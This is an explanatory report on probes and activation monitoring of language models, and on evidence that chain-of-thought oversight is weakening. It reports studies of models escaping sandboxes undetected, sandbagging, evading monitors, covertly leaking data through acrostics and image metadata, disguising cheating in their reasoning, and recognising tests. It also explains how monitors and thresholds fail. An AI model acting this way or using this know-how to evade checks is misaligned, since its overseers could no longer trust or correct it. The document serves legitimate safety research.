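# Robust and generalisable methods for analysing the internal states of AI models

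## What is a model's internal state, and how is it read?

The internal states of an AI model are the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. In large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, these numbers form long lists called activations. Activations carry information about the text the model is processing, including information that doesn't appear in its reply. The field of interpretability tries to read this information. Its simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and estimates, for example, whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. AI companies already run probes on live traffic to catch misuse. However, interpretability methods are often fragile, and one that works on one dataset or model can fail on another.

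### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it writes a reply by adding one token at a time. Most of today's language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text (from a name to a later "she", for instance), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came in; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

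$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector at any layer equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

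An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and token, and researchers usually measure it in the residual stream. A model with 50 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector produces about 410 million numbers in the residual stream while processing a 1,000-token prompt.

A model's weights are the entries of the matrices inside its attention and MLP parts. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and every prompt until the developer trains the model further. Activations are the numbers the weights produce from one particular input, so they change with every word. Someone who wants to know what a model is doing with a particular request looks at its activations. Further training changes the weights, and with them the activations that the same text produces.

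### Concepts as directions

Individual units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so a single number in an activation usually doesn't measure one thing, such as how much the text is about cats. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

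Researchers look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. An activation with 8,192 numbers is a point in 8,192-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space, or a fixed mixture of coordinates. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions.

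There is a decent argument that models store information along fixed directions. Layers read from the residual stream using linear operations, which amount to many dot products, so later layers can easily pick up information stored this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that transformers rescale activations as they go, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length. However, models seem to hold far more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others.

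The linear representation hypothesis is a working assumption with known exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists supporting cases such as sentiment, political leaning and the latitude of places, alongside concepts that take other shapes. Some models arrange numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, and the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent because Sunday leads back to Monday.

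Lee and colleagues' most instructive case is a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones in the model's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes trained to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. The information was in the activations, but the first probes used the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset, and that evidence from one model does not guarantee the same result in a model with different training data or architecture.

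The strong version, that every concept has its own direction, is thus almost certainly false. Monitoring only requires the concept of interest to be roughly linear in the model being monitored. But *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes separating two classes with a flat boundary from having a consistent direction for the concept. A flat boundary can separate the examples in one dataset even if the concept doesn't shift activations the same way everywhere.

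### Building a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared it to a thermometer because it takes a reading inside the network without affecting it.

The simplest way to find a direction that separates two classes is to run labelled examples of both through the model, average the activations for each class, and subtract one average from the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* on true and false statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

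Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the average was (1, 0, 2) over honest answers and (3, 0, 1) over deceptive answers. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (2, 0, −1). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, which is 0 for the honest average and 5 for the deceptive average. The threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new answer with activation (2.5, 1, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

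The arithmetic also shows the main weakness. Suppose the deceptive examples are also longer than the honest ones and the second coordinate tracks length, so that the deceptive average is (3, 4, 1). The direction becomes (2, 4, −1) and the threshold 10.5. The probe now flags a long honest answer at (1, 4, 2), which scores 16, and misses a short deceptive one at (3, 0, 1), which scores 5, because it has mostly learned length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real activations, where other factors that co-occur with the target in the examples can contaminate the direction.

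The other standard method is logistic regression, which learns the direction by trial and correction. It gives a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction, a list of learned numbers of the same length as $h$, and $b$ is a single learned number that sets the position of the boundary. The function $\sigma$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a penalty that grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. With the direction and threshold from the first example, $w$ = (2, 0, −1) and $b$ = −2.5, the probe gives the new answer a probability of σ(4 − 2.5), or about 0.82.

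Logistic regression and difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples. If an unrelated feature varies among them and its direction partly overlaps with the one for truth, the learned direction tilts to cancel the interference. The difference of means does not tilt, because a feature that varies independently of the label has about the same average in both classes, and subtracting the means removes it. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but altering activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

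Building a probe also requires choosing which token position and layer to read. Many researchers choose the last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, the activation at the last token can draw on the entire input. Researchers usually try several layers. *The cognitive companion* (2026) fits a separate logistic regression at each of four layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Middle layers tend to perform best, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

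High accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with more weights than examples can fit its training data perfectly even if the data contain no signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe with 8,192 weights and had 100 examples, so it scored the probe only on examples outside the training set. It then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure the probe's accuracy when the labels are meaningless.

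A probe might also be responding to vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on the wording alone. The classifier was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.50, which is chance, whereas the published probes from *The Geometry of Truth* had reached 0.96 and 0.99, so those probes were not relying on surface wording.

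An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that the model never goes on to use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is good evidence of use. Barez and colleagues note that the absence of a change proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A monitor for deception doesn't need this evidence, since a reliable correlate of deception is useful even if the model doesn't use it. However, a mere correlate may stop accompanying the deception when circumstances change.

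### From score to monitor

A monitor acts when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Google DeepMind that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitor takes the activation for every token at one middle layer and combines them into a single score. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags, but misses more attacks. The DeepMind team gave most weight to false positives.

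They also tested a version with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and has a separate language model check the rest. This version used the language model on fewer than 10% of requests and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars are wide.

AI agents run commands and use other software on a user's behalf, and a monitor can read an agent's internal state before it acts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the action then be allowed, sent for review, confined to a sandbox, or blocked until a person approves.

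Monitoring that reads activations is called white-box. Black-box monitoring reads only the model's text and actions, including any chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A common black-box monitor is a second language model instructed to look for trouble. It is flexible but expensive. According to Kramár and colleagues, it can double the cost of running the system if it is about as capable as the model it watches. A probe adds very little cost because the model computes the activations anyway.

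White-box monitoring can also detect what isn't visible in the text. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which presents a black-box tool, acknowledges that a text matcher would miss a prompt written to draw out flattery without any flattering words, but that the prompt might still show up in the activations. White-box methods need access to the model's internals, though. The developer has that access, as does anyone running a model with public weights, but ordinary customers of Claude or Gemini do not.

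A monitor that reads text can also last longer than a probe, because it can move to a new model unchanged. Developers train a probe for one model and one task, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that they even train it for one numerical precision.

Probes are one of several methods for reading a model's internal state. Sparse autoencoders break activations into learned directions without labelled examples, and circuit tracing follows how parts of a network combine to produce a particular output. More recently, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Probes take much less compute to run than the others, but they detect only properties for which someone has already collected examples.

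## Why do researchers treat this as a priority for monitoring?

AI companies now monitor their models mainly by reading what the models write and do. This evidence may become less informative as models improve, which would leave activations as the main source. The methods for reading activations are immature. Nobody has shown that text monitoring will fail, but several measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest it is becoming weaker, and at least one changed years earlier than forecast.

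### What monitors read today

AI companies, outside testers and governments already use language models to monitor other models during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

*What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later, and that Anthropic staff read roughly thirty summaries a week from a layered pipeline. The article covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who also found that when a lab introduces a new model, text monitors keep applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tool-using traffic of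 GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for customers as well as staff.

These monitors sometimes need only an agent's actions. For example, they can flag an agent that deletes a company's backups without seeing its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder case, sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and its actions look the same either way, but its written reasoning can show which is true. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors reading the chain of thought outperformed those reading only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

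Researchers have worried for some time about relying on models' written reasoning to monitor them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it may be fragile. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects technical and commercial pressures to threaten it. Some safety work could threaten it too. For example, process supervision, in which developers grade a model's reasoning steps as well as its answer, might make models safer but also make their written reasoning a worse guide to what they are doing.

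### What experts expect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) in May 2026. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and judged that it probably will unless developers intervene.

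Researchers argue that oversight works today because of properties that current models happen to have. The models reason, store memories and pass messages to one another in readable text. If a developer gave a model a memory made of vectors, or let its weights keep changing between sessions, an investigator could no longer just read what the model had remembered. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

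Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative signal at present, but one under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone gives a minimum level of oversight, adequate only where harmful actions are obvious. Audits before release are vulnerable to evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods "a promising backstop" that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Techniques more advanced than linear probes remain experimental.

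The experts disagreed about several things that affect how much internal methods matter:

- Some expect latent reasoning, which happens in activations and not in text, to replace today's written reasoning, and others don't. If it does, one of the strongest current sources of evidence disappears.
- They differed on whether developers can prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking, undoing or resampling suspicious ones. If that is sufficient, there is less need to know what a model was computing when it acted.
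- Honeypots are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. The experts disagreed about whether the results are meaningful, and so about how much weight current alignment tests can bear.
- Developers can train a model to be honest or to make its reasoning more transparent. It is unclear whether the effect would last outside training.

*Loss of Oversight* is a collection of informed judgements, and its likelihood ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor and colleagues treat each pathway as uncertain and base their conclusion on all the pathways together. AISI and OpenAI have both published measurements since May.

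### Evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI tests many leading models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

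One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models solved problems of about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes. Both numbers are estimates, but a separate test on a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups, gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the length of task Astra completes half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly every task and the researchers had no harder ones. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

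An agent with this ability could work through a fairly complicated problem without leaving anything in the text for a monitor to find. It's less clear how well skill at competition mathematics carries over to planning something harmful in a realistic setting.

AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models would do this without being told to.

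In another experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

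Models also behave differently when they think someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models.

OpenAI reported the most detailed comparison, between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test the model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated. OpenAI scores the monitor by

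$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nobody.

Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they read only the chain of thought or everything. OpenAI traced most of the gap to shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but not everywhere. In one test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a coding test that rewarded cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary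 restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule.

Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, since Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced it. But in a test where both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. According to OpenAI, Astra scored higher on that test because it was worse at hiding the figures, not because it was less intent on hiding them.

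OpenAI encouraged Astra to evade its monitors. Mentioning a monitor could cause Astra to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes let it evade detection. When prompted to, it could also sandbag without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This limits the danger, because Astra would still leave evidence on tasks too hard to do without writing out its reasoning.

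The largest change was in chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. This ability is a bad sign for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning can make it misleading. In March 2026 it looked weak. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Its predecessor GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times. By September, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These three scores are comparable and show a steep rise over two model releases. The March score isn't directly comparable with them because it is for longer reasoning, which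 is harder to control.

The March study also found that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good results, cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. But Astra's controllability increased during that training, and OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture are not responsible.

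Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified some likely causes. Models that predict text more accurately before further training, and models with certain architectural changes, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Developers train bigger models largely to get better text prediction, so that cause in particular will be hard to remove.

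Astra's release led to a public dispute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called its ability to solve hard mathematics without writing "extremely concerning", according to TNW (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to The Stack, AISI reviewed the model independently and agreed with OpenAI that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

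### Turning to internal states

A model that solves a problem without writing anything still has to compute the answer, and the computation passes through its activations. This is the main reason internal methods become more attractive as models' text becomes less informative. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, along with confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. It has also committed not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not yet published, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

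Information in a model's activations is only useful if someone can read it, and the probes now in production give limited reassurance that this is possible. Google DeepMind's cyberattack monitor, for example, looks for something already in the text, the user's request. A plan the model hasn't stated is harder to detect, because researchers have few confirmed examples to train a probe on and the model they most need to monitor is usually the newest one.

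The interpretability agenda of the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that supports outside research, asks about this directly. Under lie detection, UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks how researchers can argue that techniques developed in one context, or on current models, will work on future ones. It breaks the problem into narrower questions:

- Are there universal mechanisms of lying, which any advanced AI system would have to use in order to deceive? If so, a detector for them could work across models.
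- Do lie detectors that work on weak models also work on more capable ones?
- How much worse do detectors become if developers train models against them? This can happen by accident, when a detector's verdicts leak into the training data.
- Can researchers separate an intent to deceive from neighbouring concepts, such as whether a statement is true or what the model takes the user to believe?

AISI lists these as established problems. It knows of no earlier work on some of them, including whether several detectors together can outperform a single probe and whether activation monitoring would work better alongside deliberate interrogation. Questioning lets an investigator target a particular claim, and the activations might reveal a lie that isn't apparent from the answers. AISI also asks whether training a model to keep secrets might make white-box detection easier.

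The agenda also covers future models. These may use concepts that people don't have, so AISI proposes testing current tools on superhuman chess programs and models of biological data. Researchers often work out what an internal feature means by highlighting the words that activate it, and AISI doubts that this would still work on models that do much of their reasoning internally.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to want evidence beyond behaviour. It had more than 100 contributing experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves well because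 it recognises the test, more behavioural testing of the same kind won't help much. The Alignment Project asks whether interpretability could detect or prevent that recognition.

### Reasons for doubt

AISI judges that existing oversight mostly works, but predicts in the same summary that it will decline. Taylor, giving a personal view, calls current oversight "pretty decent" and adds that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, either by reading the chain of thought or because the system admits it. Researchers can also usually find a hidden goal they have given a model, if the model is aware of it, for example by using white-box techniques or by writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue.

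Most of the alarming results also come from tests in which researchers told a model to evade its monitors or removed its safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. But low rates of misbehaviour are weaker evidence when a model often suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research made this point about its own favourable results from evaluating Astra for deception.

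Written reasoning may also stay informative in the cases that matter most, because a long, difficult act of sabotage probably requires long reasoning, and AISI found that models still struggle to control their reasoning at great length. Monitors also caught nearly all the complicated escapes. The 40-minute result weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning than they used to, but there is still an upper limit. OpenAI is also studying whether it can reverse the increase in controllability in future models.

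It is unclear whether internal methods would add anything to monitoring a model's text. A monitor that reads activations has to catch cases that a text monitor misses, at a tolerable false-positive rate, and experiments comparing the two give mixed results. AISI also includes human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's models that may not last, so the pressures that make text less informative could make activations less informative too. Researchers who take the recent trends seriously therefore need methods that keep working as models change. They need some of these methods soon, because in 2026 Astra reached a level of unwritten reasoning that forecasters had expected around the end of the decade.

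## What must a method do to count as robust and generalisable?

A robust method keeps working when conditions vary, and a generalisable one works on cases it was not trained on. These ideas overlap, so it is more useful to ask which changes a method must handle. Most studies test only one or two kinds of change, and readers can easily take the results as evidence about the others.

### Five kinds of change

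A monitor in use may meet any of these:

- New inputs. Users bring topics, languages, lengths and formats that the training examples lacked.
- New forms of the same behaviour. A monitor for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, will meet tricks that nobody had invented when its developers built it.
- Further training. The developer updates the model without replacing it.
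- A different model. The developer switches to a new model, whose activations may not even have the same length.
- A different architecture. The new model computes in a different way, and may lack the layer-by-layer vectors that the method reads.

These changes break a probe for different reasons. When only the inputs change, the model still computes the same activations for any given text, and the probe fails if its direction tracked something that was merely correlated with the target in the training data. Further training changes the model's weights, which can make even a correct direction inaccurate. A direction from one model is meaningless in another, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and differ between models. Researchers then have to train a new probe, and can reuse at most the examples, the choice of layer and the training method. A probe can therefore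 be reliable on every topic but useless after a model upgrade, and a training procedure can work on every model but still produce probes that fail on long documents.

Accuracy can drop sharply when a different model interprets the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama 3 to answer factual questions from Llama 3's activations. It answered 41–84% correctly, depending on the type of question. Ministral, a model of similar size from another company, answered 0–20% correctly after training for the same task on the same activations.

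Even within one model, improving a method on one form of a behaviour can make it worse on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack. Some of these detectors score a prompt by comparing it with stored examples. Changing the examples to catch one family better could make the detector worse at catching others.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

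Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts are bad and a monitor catches 90 of them. Its usefulness then depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Bad transcripts caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

At a 1% false positive rate, reviewers would read more than a hundred innocent transcripts for every bad one. At 0.01%, nearly half of the transcripts they read would be bad. Monitors from the top and bottom rows could still both have an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC weights every pair of bad and harmless transcripts equally, so it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all traffic. The range between 0.01% and 1% makes up only about 1% of the false positive rates it averages over.

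The share of a monitor's flags that are right also depends on how rare the bad cases are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour before it happens, reports that if 8% of cases were bad, 89% of the flags from the monitor in the top row would be right. It takes the 8% from the share of malicious requests among user queries, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If the real figure is far lower, as it probably is for serious misbehaviour, a monitor that looks good at 8% could still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

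A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every case of misbehaviour at a given threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B that met malicious instructions planted in the results of its own tool calls. A monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out those instructions, and its AUROC was 0.922. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. That is a small sample, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64% and 72% of cases at the same 5% setting, so the failure isn't universal.

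Agents add another complication, because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of flagging a benign task, and twenty have a 64% chance. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless it is specified as per token, per message or per task.

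### Thresholds that stop fitting

A monitor can still rank cases correctly when its threshold no longer works. The deception probe in the earlier worked example had average scores of 0 for honest answers and 5 for deceptive ones, with a threshold of 2.5. If real users' formatting added 2 to every score, the averages would become 2 and 7. The ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but the average honest answer would be only half a point below the threshold, and many honest answers would cross it. Moving the threshold to 4.5 would fix this, but the operator would need to know to do it.

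A detector's false-positive rate can rise on prompts from a new source, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they tested jailbreak detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts on Llama 2, 11.6% on Llama 3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. A plain linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8%.

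A threshold can also become too lenient on new kinds of text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of ordinary text exceeded a probe's threshold, compared with 12.7% of chat instructions and 3.8% of answers full of numbers. The lower rate may mean that the probe misses more of what it should detect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training, and finds that the best cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.01 rather than the usual 0.5.

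The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold on real traffic. This requires only harmless examples, but a strict limit on false positives requires many. If a developer places the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate still exceeds a limit $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 cases for a limit of 5%, and about 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 Dolly prompts, enough for a 5% limit, so their false alarms came from the difference between Dolly and real users' prompts. When they reset the thresholds on real prompts, false alarms were better controlled. At the new thresholds, however, the detectors mostly missed whole families of attack, including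 some with a high AUROC.

### Checks that a sound study needs

Probes take little compute to train and often score well, but interpreting a good score takes deliberate effort. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main difficulties. First, someone has to define a concept precisely enough to label examples of it, so a probe can find only what its makers were already looking for. Second, probes pick up correlations, including accidental ones. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore use probes only to generate hypotheses about what a model uses, and confirm these in other ways.

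Some researchers recommend testing a method on data that differ from its training data in ways relevant to the task. Earlier studies, for example, had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user messages and taken the probes' success as a sign that models recognise tests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote ordinary messages in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe had learned to recognise layout, so it labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests but none of the conversational test prompts.

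Devbunova then trained a second probe on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, and the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. But the test examples came from the same four datasets as the training examples, so the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

A baseline that sees only the text guards against a different mistake, which is crediting a method with reading a model's internal states when it is only recovering the prompt. Li and colleagues applied this check to methods that use a language model to put activations into words. On a standard set of factual questions, two such methods scored 0.64 and 0.38 with Llama 3, while the same model scored 0.64 when given the original text and no activations. Success on these questions therefore can't show that the methods reveal what a model knows, although researchers had treated it as evidence of that. Similarly,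 *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as probes at detecting harmful requests within a single dataset.

Gao gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so the activations can't contain anything about the outcome that the complete input lacks, and a perfect reader of the full text would never need them. Real monitors are far from perfect readers, and activations may put the relevant information in a form that is much easier to use. To demonstrate this advantage, a study has to show that a monitor using activations beats a text classifier that sees everything the model saw up to the same moment.

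Sometimes the probe does the work itself. Given enough capacity and data, it can learn a task from scratch, and its accuracy then says little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Random tags follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

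| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network would have scored almost as well on nonsense labels. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to tell apart, rather than from representing grammar better.

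Researchers now design controls to test for the shortcuts they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning, inserted into another run, will let the model answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had learned more than position.

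Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

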